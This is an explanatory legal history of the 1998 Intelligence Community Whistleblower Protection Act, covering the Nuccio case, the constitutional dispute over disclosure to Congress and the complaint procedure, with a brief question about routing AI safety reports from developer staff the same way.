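# The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act: how classified complaints reach Congress, and whether AI safety reports could go the same way

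## Why classified complaints need a route of their own

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (the 1998 Act) gives employees and contractors of United States intelligence agencies a way to tell Congress about serious problems they cannot describe without revealing secrets. They do so through an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it. Federal employees whose complaints involve no secrets have less need of such a law, because they can usually talk to a newspaper, a lawyer or a member of Congress without committing a security offence. In an intelligence agency, the evidence itself is often secret, and secrecy rules determine who may hear it.

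### Classification, clearances and "need to know"

Those rules come mostly from the president. Classification is a formal decision by an authorised official that releasing certain information would damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels according to the damage an official could reasonably expect: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall under one of eight headings, which include military plans, foreign relations, cryptology, and intelligence sources and methods. Finally, the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone else produce it.

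A security clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Under a separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, the finding rests on an investigation of the person's background. To see particular information, a clearance holder must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement, for which the government uses Standard Form 312, and have a "need to know" that information. Obama defined this need as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires the information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on one country's missiles therefore has no general right to read about another country's spies.

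A reporter fails all of these tests, and so does a private lawyer without a clearance. A lawyer who holds a clearance from earlier work still lacks the need to know until someone in the executive branch decides otherwise. Giving classified material to any of them is an unauthorised disclosure, even if the employee only wants to ask whether a complaint would be legal. Under Obama's order the penalties include reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information, even for negligent disclosures. Nearly all intelligence jobs require a clearance, so an officer who loses access usually loses their career as well as their job. The employee also risks prison under criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act of 1917.

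The same order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This gives a whistleblower only limited protection. The penalties for disclosure apply to "properly classified" information, so an employee could argue afterwards that the classification was improper, but would risk losing their career, and perhaps going to prison, if the argument failed. It is safer to challenge the classification through the agency's own procedure and then appeal to a panel drawn from several departments, but that procedure settles only whether the information should be secret, not whether anyone broke the law. These two questions often have little to do with each other. For example, an agency may have a good reason to hide how it intercepts a certain kind of message, and may also be intercepting messages that no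 court has authorized it to intercept.

If the executive branch decides who needs to know, an officer who brings classified evidence of wrongdoing to a senator may be giving it to someone whose need to know nobody has approved. Congress rejected that view when it passed the 1998 Act. In the law's opening findings, Congress declared that it has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a legislative history written for Congress's research office, quotes these findings. Presidents have not simply conceded the point, and much of the later trouble with the route comes from this disagreement.

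### The general whistleblower law and its exclusion

The civil service already had a whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which strengthened an existing ban on managers punishing employees for certain disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste of money, abuse of power by an official, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Forbidden punishments include dismissal, transfers, bad performance evaluations and orders to undergo psychiatric testing.

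Under the section, protection currently depends on who receives the disclosure. Employees may disclose wrongdoing to anyone, including the press, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for reasons of national defence or foreign affairs. They may still take such material to an inspector general or to the Special Counsel, who heads a separate agency for federal whistleblower cases. They may disclose classified information to Congress under this section only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

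Intelligence officers do not get even this much, because the section's definition of "agency" excludes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The president may also exclude any other agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. DeVine describes the exclusion as covering everyone in the intelligence community, but the statutory text is a little narrower. An analyst in a small intelligence office inside the Treasury, for example, is excluded only if a president has excluded that office. Staff at the large agencies are clearly excluded, and they had to look elsewhere for a lawful way to complain and for protection if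 they did.

### Inspectors general

In 1998 Congress gave intelligence whistleblowers a route through an existing office, the inspector general. According to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, an August 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service, federal bodies now have 70 statutory inspectors general, 63 of them under the Inspector General Act of 1978. They audit programmes, investigate misconduct and recommend changes. The Senate committee behind the 1978 law wanted to end the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. An inspector general therefore runs no programmes, hires staff independently, has direct access to the agency's records and can subpoena documents. The office also takes complaints from employees and is supposed to protect their identity. The agency head cannot stop an investigation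 except, in some cases, on national security grounds, which is a large exception at an intelligence agency.

The 1978 law requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of fraud and other serious problems. The agency head needs the information to fix the problems, and Congress needs it in case the agency head doesn't fix them or is part of them. In a "seven-day letter", an inspector general immediately reports an especially serious or flagrant problem to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. The 1998 Act uses much the same process for complaints that begin with an employee.

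An employee with a classified complaint can show the evidence to the inspector general's staff without making an unauthorised disclosure, because the staff work inside the secrecy system. They also have a legal connection to Congress that the employee lacks. But the complaint then depends on the independence of one official, the inspector general, and that independence is limited.

The president nominates half of the 70 inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation, and heads of agencies and other federal bodies appoint the rest. The law requires that they be chosen without regard to political affiliation, for their integrity and demonstrated ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. The president can remove any inspector general whom a president appointed, and almost none of the 70 has a fixed term. The Congressional Research Service lists a requirement of good cause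 for removal, such as neglect of duty, only for the inspector general of the Postal Service. For most of the others, the main safeguard is that both houses of Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. For the inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence community as a whole, the law requires advance notice only to the two intelligence committees. The notice gives legislators time to object but no power to veto the removal.

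### The agencies and their overseers in Congress

The intelligence community consists of 18 federal agencies and offices that do intelligence work. Some, such as the CIA, are independent, and others are part of larger departments. Four of the biggest belong to the Department of Defense. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates all 18. Congress created that post in 2004, after the 1998 Act had set up a procedure that ran through the individual agencies. ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports the latest appointment, which the Senate confirmed 51 to 47 along party lines in July 2026. Tulsi Gabbard held the post in 2025, when an intelligence employee filed a complaint about her.

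The DNI's office has its own inspector general, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), whose remit covers the whole community. Congress created the position in the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 2010, and Christopher Fox has held it since October 2025. Employees of any of the 18 bodies can bring a complaint to the ICIG instead of their own inspector general. In that case, the DNI must forward the complaint to Congress.

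The route ends at the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. These committees oversee the intelligence agencies for Congress, which cannot debate most of the agencies' work in public. The law requires the president to keep them informed of covert actions, which are secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge.

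A smaller group, the "Gang of Eight", consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each intelligence committee. It goes back to 1980, when President Jimmy Carter sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran and told the committees only after it had failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) recounts that Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, feared that Carter's silence reflected distrust of the committees. Bayh suggested that future presidents could tell fewer members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Later that year Congress allowed presidents to tell only the Gang of Eight about exceptionally sensitive covert actions.

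Supporters of the arrangement argue that it protects operations while keeping Congress involved, and that the eight can take objections to the president or try to cut off funding. Critics reply that members cannot oversee anything if they can't take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to colleagues on the committee. This objection is especially strong for a whistleblower's complaint, because someone usually has to check documents and interview witnesses, and committee staff do most of that work. The 1980 provision covers only covert action, and the 1998 Act directs complaints to the intelligence committees without mentioning the eight.

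Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026 (Curlee 2026, *After Good Faith*), so the committee chairs are due to pass to them when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### What Congress enacted in 1998

Under the 1998 Act, an employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" first takes the complaint to an inspector general. An urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress or a deliberate withholding from it, or reprisal against someone who reported such things; differences of opinion about policy do not count. The inspector general has a short deadline to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency head then has another to send it to the intelligence committees, and may add comments. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the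 complainant may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow that official's security instructions. Despite the word "Protection" in its title, the Act gave an employee no remedy against reprisal, DeVine notes, and it barred the courts from reviewing what officials did with a complaint. The first specific safeguards against reprisal came in 2012.

Sympathy for whistleblowers is one reason to give classified complaints their own route, and security is another. DeVine sets out the argument that people who trust an official channel are more likely to use it and so protect secrets, while people who distrust it may stay silent or leak. The argument is plausible and appeals to legislators who care mainly about security as well as to those who care mainly about oversight. But a complaint goes to Congress through an agency head who may be its subject, or who may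 serve at the pleasure of a president who is. Trust in the route therefore depends on whether it delivers complaints to Congress even when the executive branch would prefer that it did not.

Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face a related difficulty. They may have evidence that a model or their employer's conduct poses a serious danger, but may be unable to publish it without breaking a promise of confidentiality or exposing hazardous information. Little of this evidence is likely to be classified, because the government can classify only information in which it has a stake of its own. Developers protect their information mainly through contracts and trade-secret law, whereas intelligence agencies rely on clearances. Could a route like the one Congress built in 1998 also carry AI safety reports?

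## 1995 to 1998: the dispute over who may authorise disclosure to Congress

The 1998 Act grew out of the case of Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who lost his security clearance after telling a congressman about a CIA source in Guatemala. The congressman sat on the House intelligence committee, which oversees the CIA, but the executive branch maintained that Nuccio had no right to decide for himself that the congressman should know.

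### The Nuccio case

Nuccio handled American efforts to broker peace in Guatemala's civil war. The work put him in contact with Jennifer Harbury, an American lawyer whose husband, the guerrilla commander Efraín Bámaca, had disappeared in a battle with the Guatemalan army in 1992. Nuccio told Harbury and several members of Congress that the government had little useful information about Bámaca's fate. In late 1994 he learned of intelligence reports linking Julio Roberto Alpirez, a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll, to Bámaca's death in captivity and to the murder of an American innkeeper.

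According to *Nuccio Dispute Follows Guatemala Controversy* (Lippman, 1996), Nuccio waited months for colleagues who had access to the same reports to act. On March 17, 1995, he identified Alpirez to Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat, and described the CIA connection. Five days later, Torricelli made the story public in a letter to President Bill Clinton, with a copy to the New York Times.

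In 1996 the president's Intelligence Oversight Board concluded that reports placing Alpirez at the innkeeper's murder were inaccurate, and that the evidence did not show he had executed Bámaca. But the board found that the CIA had failed in its legal duty to tell the intelligence committees about the reports. The CIA's director acknowledged that the agency's inspector general had already reached a similar finding (Deutch (1996), in *DCI John Deutch Statement on Intelligence Oversight Board*). Officials did brief the House committee privately in February 1995, six weeks before Nuccio acted, but Torricelli missed the session. Kornbluh, in *Empire Strikes Back*, could not establish what the officials told the committee.

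The State Department reprimanded Nuccio and let him keep his clearance for a probationary year. The CIA overruled that decision and, on September 19, 1996, revoked his access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, closely restricted material about intelligence sources and methods. Besides the unauthorised conversation with Torricelli, the CIA accused Nuccio of hiding from his superiors that Torricelli meant to go public, giving classified information to reporters and failing to cooperate with investigators. Nuccio admitted only the conversation, which he called an error in judgment but not a violation of the law. John Deutch, the CIA's director, appointed three former officials to review the decision. They recommended against Nuccio, and on December 5 Deutch accepted their advice, adding that Nuccio could reapply in a year (Government Executive's *Deutch Denies Clearance Appeal* (1996)).

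Accounts conflict on whether Nuccio had permission to talk to Torricelli. Lippman reported that nobody had authorised it, but Kornbluh, who sympathised with Nuccio, wrote that he had cleared the meeting with the State Department's legislative affairs bureau. The Justice Department found no violation of the law protecting secret agents' names, because Torricelli's committee seat entitled him to receive the information. Deutch wrote to Nuccio of "serious errors in judgement". Nuccio resigned in February 1997 and went to work for Torricelli, by then a senator.

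That month White House staff drafted answers for Anthony Lake, Clinton's nominee to succeed Deutch, in case senators asked about the affair. In the draft, now in the Clinton Library, they wrote that the issue was how Nuccio had conveyed the information and whether he understood that Torricelli would publish it, not whether Congress should have had it. This was a considerable concession, because if Congress was entitled to the information, the remaining dispute was over who could authorise its delivery.

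### The president's claim

Deutch's panel had put that question to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding. OLC replied on November 26, 1996, in an opinion titled *Access to Classified Information*, which is also the title of the executive order on clearances. OLC took no position on what Nuccio had done.

OLC took its central argument from a brief that the Justice Department filed in the Supreme Court in 1989. According to the brief, the president's roles as commander of the armed forces, head of the executive branch and representative of the country abroad require "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over collecting, keeping and sharing national security information, with no exception for Congress. OLC concluded that someone acting on the president's behalf must decide on each disclosure. In its view, a statute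 giving junior employees a right to make that decision would be unconstitutional because it would take the decision away from the president.

The panel also asked whether an employee with a clearance could decide that a particular member of Congress had a need to know. OLC answered "most assuredly 'no.'" Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, because the executive branch presumes elected officers to be trustworthy, but they must still have a need to know. Each agency uses its own established channels to decide whether they do. Accounts conflict over whether Nuccio had permission, and OLC suggested that the panel find out what channels the State Department had used in 1995.

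Randolph Moss, a senior OLC lawyer, developed the argument in testimony to the House committee on May 20, 1998, which the Department of Justice published as *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998). Much of his argument was historical. In 1792 the House asked George Washington for papers about a failed military expedition. His cabinet advised him to release what the public good permitted and refuse anything whose disclosure would injure the public. Washington released the papers, but only after the House narrowed its request to those "of a public nature". Two years later he withheld parts of some diplomatic correspondence from the Senate. In 1796 James Madison, then a member of the House, conceded that a president could withhold information even when Congress had a legitimate purpose in asking for it.

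Moss accepted that Congress needs evidence of executive misconduct to do its job, but he objected to weighing that need against secrecy in advance. He argued that a legislator drafting a general rule cannot know which secret a future employee will disclose or what will be happening in the world at the time. A president who keeps the decision can weigh the actual case and negotiate with the committees over what they see.

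The history supports an occasional presidential power to withhold information from Congress, but it supports the broader claim that every disclosure needs authorisation less strongly. In the episodes from the 1790s, Congress asked for documents and the president considered how to answer. None involved a subordinate offering Congress evidence of wrongdoing by superiors, and no statute protected such a person.

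### How much Egan decided

Moss also relied on a 1988 Supreme Court decision, Department of the Navy v. Egan. The Navy had refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked on the Trident submarine, and then removed him from his job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court held that the board had no authority to review the reasons for refusing the clearance. It reasoned that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the role of commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

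In 1996 OLC had cited Egan for a narrower point, that the general whistleblower law did not forbid taking away an employee's clearance as punishment. Moss cited it to support the president's constitutional power over what Congress may learn.

Two scholars disputed that reading in February 1998 at hearings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published as *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998). Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist at the Congressional Research Service, pointed out that Egan was a disagreement between two parts of the executive branch over what a statute meant. The Justice Department's own brief in the case had described it that way. Fisher also quoted the judgment's qualification that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Peter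 Raven-Hansen, a law professor at George Washington University, argued that the Court had recognised the president's authority over secrets without holding that the president alone has it.

They were right about what the Court decided, and Moss himself described the question in Egan as statutory. The passage on presidential power is still a considered statement by the Supreme Court, and it helps a president when Congress has not legislated. Under a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. Fisher placed Egan in the middle category. If a statute had permitted disclosure, a president who punished it would have been in the weakest position. The president could still have won if the Constitution gave the office exclusive control of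 secrets, because Congress cannot take away an exclusive power. Egan did not settle whether the Constitution does so, which was the point in dispute.

In 1988 a federal judge, Oliver Gasch, sided with the executive and struck down a spending law that restricted the use of nondisclosure agreements to keep employees from communicating with Congress. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year, in American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel, and told Gasch not to rule on the two branches' relative powers unless he had to. He then dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question. OLC based its 1996 opinion on the government's brief from this litigation, whose argument the Supreme Court had declined to adopt.

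### Congress's reply

Legislators answered that the Constitution divides responsibility for national security, so control of the relevant information must also be divided. Raven-Hansen observed that no clause expressly gives the president control of intelligence. The only clause that explicitly provides for government secrecy allows each house of Congress to keep parts of its journal secret. If command of the armed forces implies a power over secrets, so do Congress's powers to provide for the common defence and make rules for those forces.

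Raven-Hansen concluded from this that where the Constitution only implies a power, courts weigh the intrusion on the president against Congress's need. Under this test, Congress's claim is strongest when an employee has evidence that officials lied to Congress, which must otherwise trust the executive to police its own honesty. The claim is also strong for evidence of lawbreaking, but weaker for "gross mismanagement" or waste, terms so broad that employees could easily misapply them. Raven-Hansen and a colleague, William Banks, thought the Senate's original proposal constitutional as a whole, but they called the question "closer" for everything except false statements. They advised senators to confine disclosures to the intelligence committees, which had rules for protecting secrets.

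The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 also supported Congress's position. Congress passed it to override "gag orders" issued by Theodore Roosevelt in 1902 and William Howard Taft in 1909, which stopped federal employees from approaching Congress except through their department heads. In its current form, the Act provides that employees' right to petition Congress, or to give information to either house, a committee or a member, "may not be interfered with or denied".

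The provision makes no exception for secrets. When Congress re-enacted it in 1978, the negotiators from the two chambers wrote that limits on public disclosure were not meant to limit what employees could tell Congress. But the 1912 debates were about workplace grievances and department heads who hid the facts, and the modern classification system came later. OLC avoided a direct clash by concluding that the Act gave no right to furnish classified information. Fisher told senators that he knew of no constitutional challenge to the Act before 1996, but the Justice Department had already adopted OLC's narrow reading in its 1989 brief. The text favours Congress, but only if Congress has the constitutional power to override the president here. The provision also names no remedy, and it did not preserve Nuccio's clearance.

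### The Senate bill and the House bill

In 1997 the Senate passed an intelligence authorisation bill, 98 to 1. Section 306 of the bill would have required the president to tell executive branch employees that they could lawfully give Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing. The administration called the provision unconstitutional and threatened a veto. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a non-binding statement that members of Congress have "equal standing" with executive officials to receive classified information.

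Senators returned to the idea in S. 1668. A floor notice, *S. 1668 -- The Disclosure to Congress Act of 1998* (1998), allotted the bill 20 minutes of debate and allowed no amendments. The Senate passed it in March 1998 by 93 votes to 1. The bill would have required the president to inform intelligence employees and contractors that they could take classified information to an appropriate committee of Congress, without approval from anyone in their agency, if they reasonably believed it was direct and specific evidence of misconduct. Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, presented this partly as a way to prevent leaks, because people who might otherwise go to a reporter would have a "safe harbor" in Congress. The administration threatened another veto.

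Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, based his approach on what intelligence officers would be willing to use. Committee members and staff questioned junior and mid-level officers, along with agency psychologists. They heard that officers feared reprisal, were reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside their own agency, and wanted a protected path through their inspectors general. The committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), gives no count of the people questioned, so the interviews are better evidence that officers shared these concerns than of how widespread the concerns were.

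Goss first asked the agencies to create such a path by regulation. The White House refused in April 1998, although the CIA issued its own version in July. By then Goss had introduced a House bill, H.R. 3829, the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). It set out the route that Congress later enacted, but gave the inspector general 60 days (the law now allows 14) to judge whether a complaint appeared credible. The agency head then had seven days to forward it. The original bill made this the "sole process" for such complaints. It also let the agency head withhold a complaint "in the exceptional case" to protect vital interests, as long as the committees received the reasons within seven days.

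That withholding power was central to Moss's view that H.R. 3829 was constitutional and S. 1668 was not. Other officials defended the power on practical grounds. The CIA's general counsel, Robert McNamara, described a whistleblower who might reveal to a whole committee a covert action that the president had disclosed only to the Gang of Eight. He also said that word of an espionage investigation might reach the suspect. A State Department lawyer recalled Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China, which a leak could have wrecked. The committee called these examples "compelling". Other witnesses condemned the power as an unprecedented surrender of Congress's rights.

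Goss then proposed to delete it. He thought an agency head worried about an extremely sensitive disclosure should talk to the committee, as agency heads already did. The committee also dropped the "sole process" language after administration officials and outside witnesses argued for keeping other ways to reach Congress.

| | S. 1668, as passed by the Senate | H.R. 3829, as introduced | H.R. 3829, as approved by the committee |
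|---|---|---|---|
| Where the employee takes the information | Directly to an appropriate committee of Congress | To an inspector general | To an inspector general |
| Agency head's power to withhold it | None | "In the exceptional case", with reasons to the committees | None in the text |
| Other ways to reach Congress | Remain open | Closed for urgent concerns | Remain open |
| Moss's testimony in May 1998 | Unconstitutional | Constitutional | Came before these changes |

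The committee was less united than the Senate had been. On July 23 Norman Dicks, its senior Democrat, offered a substitute for the bill. The substitute failed on a 7–7 tie, with every Democrat present voting for it and every Republican against. The committee then approved Goss's amended version by voice vote.

### What the compromise left open

Congress enacted the House approach in the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 1999, which opens with six findings. Congress claimed a "need to know" and declared that it shares responsibility for national security with the president, and that the two branches owe each other "comity", or mutual respect, in handling secrets. It found "no basis in law" for requiring employees to get authorisation before giving the intelligence committees classified information about wrongdoing. It also found that fear of reprisal may have kept information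 from the committees, and that an additional procedure was needed to encourage reporting.

The finding on authorisation directly contradicts OLC's position. But findings explain why Congress is legislating and do not by themselves give an employee an enforceable right. The operative part of the Act sends the complaint through the agency head. Even an employee who goes to the committees directly must first get that official's direction on how to do so securely, and Congress did not specify what happens if the official never gives it.

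Deleting the withholding power did not forbid its use. The House committee modelled its compromise on the seven-day letters that agency heads must forward to Congress under the Inspector General Act of 1978. When the Justice Department objected to an earlier version of that law on constitutional grounds, the Senate committee responsible for it answered that the forwarding requirement would "neither accept nor reject" any particular view of presidential privilege, and that the branches should resolve disputes case by case. The House committee quoted this answer at length in its 1998 report, which also rejected OLC's analysis "out of hand". It hoped the new law would also restore the earlier informal arrangement, under which agencies discouraged employees from approaching the committees directly but, as far as the committee knew, did not punish those who did.

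Clinton signed the law on October 20, 1998. He wrote in his signing statement that it avoided the constitutional defects of the Senate's version and left intact his authority to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress. He expected agency heads to delay, limit or prevent a disclosure only in exceptional circumstances, and to contact the committees promptly when they did. This power was very close to the one Goss had removed from the bill. The statement showed agency heads how the president expected them to apply the law, though it could not change the law's text.

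Because the Act bars judicial review, courts had little opportunity to choose between the two readings. The executive branch kept its position, which OLC restated in a later opinion, *Authority of Agency Officials to Prohibit Employees From Providing Information to Congress*. When senators proposed a bill similar to S. 1668 in the 2007–2008 Congress, the Department of Justice raised the same objection, again citing *Egan*.

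## The procedure enacted in 1998, step by step

The 1998 Act added its procedure to two older laws. CIA staff use the version in the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. Most other intelligence staff use section 8H of the Inspector General Act of 1978, which the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2021) prints with its later amendments. When Congress created the ICIG in 2010, it gave that office its own version. The three versions are nearly identical but differ on what happens when an agency head has a conflict of interest.

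### Who may complain, and to whom

The complainant must work for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors and intend to report to Congress. CIA staff go to the CIA's inspector general, and FBI staff go to the Justice Department's. Staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the three other large Defense Department agencies go to that department's inspector general or to a "designee", an official who accepts complaints on the inspector general's behalf. Since 2014, section 8H has also listed the ICIG as an option for anyone in the intelligence community.

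The Act covered smaller intelligence offices only if the president had formally determined that their main function was foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The same determination removes an office from the general whistleblower law. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wanted the new procedure to reach everyone whom the general law excluded, but it noted in its 1998 report that no president had yet made such a determination. An analyst in a small Treasury office therefore kept the protection of the general law but could not use the new procedure. DeVine points out that the Act also did not provide for members of the armed forces assigned to intelligence agencies, who have a separate military whistleblower law.

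These entry conditions still determine which complaints can go through the procedure. IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a complainant who withdrew their intention to report to Congress. The office ended the procedure but kept reviewing the allegations. Another complainant alleged that a defence contractor was using Top Secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The complainant's employer was neither part of the intelligence community nor one of its contractors, so the office sent the allegation to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies instead.

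### What counts as an urgent concern

Congress defined three kinds of urgent concern. The broadest is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operations of an intelligence activity involving classified information. A serious or flagrant deficiency qualifies even if nobody broke the law. The House committee's draft covered only administration and operations, and the final text added funding.

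Differences of opinion about public policy do not count as urgent concerns. An analyst could report as an urgent concern that an interception programme records Americans' calls without the required court order, but not that the programme is diplomatically reckless. Waste is harder to classify, because an analyst who objects to an expensive programme that has produced nothing may have found a serious deficiency or may simply want to spend the money on something else. The 1998 text did not expressly name the official who decides such questions, and that omission became central to the dispute over the Ukraine complaint in 2019.

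An urgent concern can also be a false statement to Congress about a material fact relating to an intelligence activity, or the wilful withholding of such a fact from Congress. The policy exclusion is not attached to this part of the definition. If an official lies to a committee during a policy debate, an employee can report the lie regardless of their own view of the policy.

Finally, an employee can report reprisal, or a threat of it, for using the procedure to report an urgent concern. The House committee explained that this gave the agency head a "nondelegable duty" to send reports of reprisal to Congress. An employee whose supervisor demoted her for complaining could therefore tell the committees, though the Act gave her no remedy for the demotion.

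This part of the definition also leaves out reprisal against people who approach a committee on their own. According to the congressional conference report, the negotiators who settled the final text agreed that employees should not face reprisal for doing so, but they put this in their explanatory statement and not in the law.

### From the inspector general to the committees

A designee who receives a complaint has seven calendar days to pass it to the inspector general. Since 2010 the law has named the inspectors general of the NSA and the three other Defense agencies as designees of the Defense Department's inspector general.

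The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". The House committee intended this to be only a limited check of the allegations as the employee reports them. Fourteen days would seldom be enough for a full investigation, and the inspector general does not have to prove the complaint before Congress can see it.

Under the original Act, the inspector general sent the agency head only complaints that appeared credible. Congress changed this in 2001, and the inspector general must now send the agency head every complaint, along with a determination of whether it appears credible. The agency head must then forward "such transmittal" to the committees. Read literally, these provisions send every complaint to Congress, credible or not. In practice, the ICIG's office follows a narrower reading. A flowchart in its 2026 report shows only apparently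 credible complaints going through the DNI to Congress, and DeVine describes the procedure the same way. The narrower reading has some logic, since employees would have less need of a direct path to the committees if every complaint reached them anyway, but it is hard to find in the statute's wording.

The flowchart also has a step before the credibility decision, and the procedure ends there if the complaint does not meet the definition of an urgent concern. The order matters because the two questions can be confused. In one recent case, a complainant alleged that a former intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers mainly citizens and permanent residents. The ICIG decided that this was not an urgent concern, partly because witnesses contradicted the complainant and no records supported the account. Those are reasons to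 doubt the evidence. Under the 1998 design, an employee whose evidence the inspector general doubts may still go to the committees, but the flowchart shows no such path for a complaint that fails the definition.

The agency head has seven calendar days after receiving the inspector general's transmittal to forward it to the intelligence committees, "together with any comments" the agency head considers appropriate. The comments can dispute the complaint or explain why the conduct was lawful. The text does not give the agency head power to edit or withhold the complaint.

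The inspector general must tell the complainant about each action within three days. The House committee also expected the inspector general to show the complainant "in some way" that the complaint had reached Congress accurately, and it let the complainant alone decide whether it had. But it gave the complainant no right to read the inspector general's report or everything sent to the committees.

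The Act bars courts from reviewing actions that an agency head or inspector general takes under the procedure. The House committee described the bar as covering "decisions", which plainly include an agency head's refusal to forward a complaint. That description weakens the argument a complainant might make that ignoring a complaint is not an "action".

### Why the complainant can leave the evidence in place

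Under the procedure, an employee does not need to take a classified file home to prove a complaint, which may be a security offence. The employee can identify the evidence in the complaint by giving the document's title, the system that holds it and the names of people who have read it. The inspector general's staff can then examine the document inside the agency.

The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives the ICIG access to any intelligence community employee or contractor it needs to question, and direct access to records of the programmes within its responsibilities. An agency cannot refuse merely because a record is highly classified or belongs to a restricted compartment. Employees and contractors who do not cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts. The ICIG may also enter an agency's premises after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating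 with the agency's inspector general.

The ICIG cannot subpoena an intelligence agency and must get its records by other means. The DNI can stop an ICIG investigation to protect "vital national security interests", but must send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. If the ICIG has tried every alternative and still cannot obtain important documents, the ICIG must report that to the committees immediately.

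Recent amendments protect people who disclose classified information to an inspector general through approved procedures, even if they lacked clearance for it. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the rules on removing and keeping classified material still apply, so a complainant should describe the file and leave it where it is.

Under this arrangement, the evidence is more likely to reach the inspector general than Congress. The law requires the inspector general to forward the "complaint or information", which DeVine takes to include all supporting material. But if the complaint only describes a file that the inspector general read on the agency's premises, the committees may have to ask the executive branch for a copy. That request could revive the old dispute over who controls classified information.

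### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an NSA contractor finds a database of intercepted calls that a court had ordered the agency to delete. On Monday, June 1, 2015, she files a complaint with the NSA's inspector general and says she wants the complaint sent to Congress. She describes where the database is and takes nothing out of the building. If every official takes the full time allowed, the complaint moves as follows.

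| Last lawful date in 2015 | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 8 | The NSA's inspector general passes the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general | 7 days from receipt |
| Sunday, June 21 | The Defense Department's inspector general finds it credible and sends it to the agency head | A 14-day period that begins on the day of receipt |
| Wednesday, June 24 | The inspector general tells the engineer about the finding and the transmittal | 3 days from the action |
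| Sunday, June 28 | The agency head forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees | 7 days from receipt |
| Wednesday, July 1 | The inspector general tells the engineer that it has gone to Congress | 3 days from the action |

Section 8H refers to "the head of the establishment", which DeVine takes to mean the head of the intelligence agency, in this case the NSA's director.

The three main time limits add up to 28 days, and June 28 is the 28th day if June 1 counts as the first. An office that starts the 14-day period on the day after receipt would take one day more. Weekends count because Congress specified calendar days. If the engineer had gone straight to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the ICIG, the total limit would have been 21 days. The House committee's draft allowed 60 days for the credibility determination, so her original filing could have taken 74 days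 under that version.

A conflict of interest can add a week or more. If the NSA's director returns the complaint on June 28 because of a conflict, the inspector general must send it to the DNI and the Secretary of Defense, who then have seven days to forward it to Congress. If the inspector general sends it the same day, it is due by July 5. But Congress set no deadline for the inspector general's step, so the total is 35 days plus however long that step takes.

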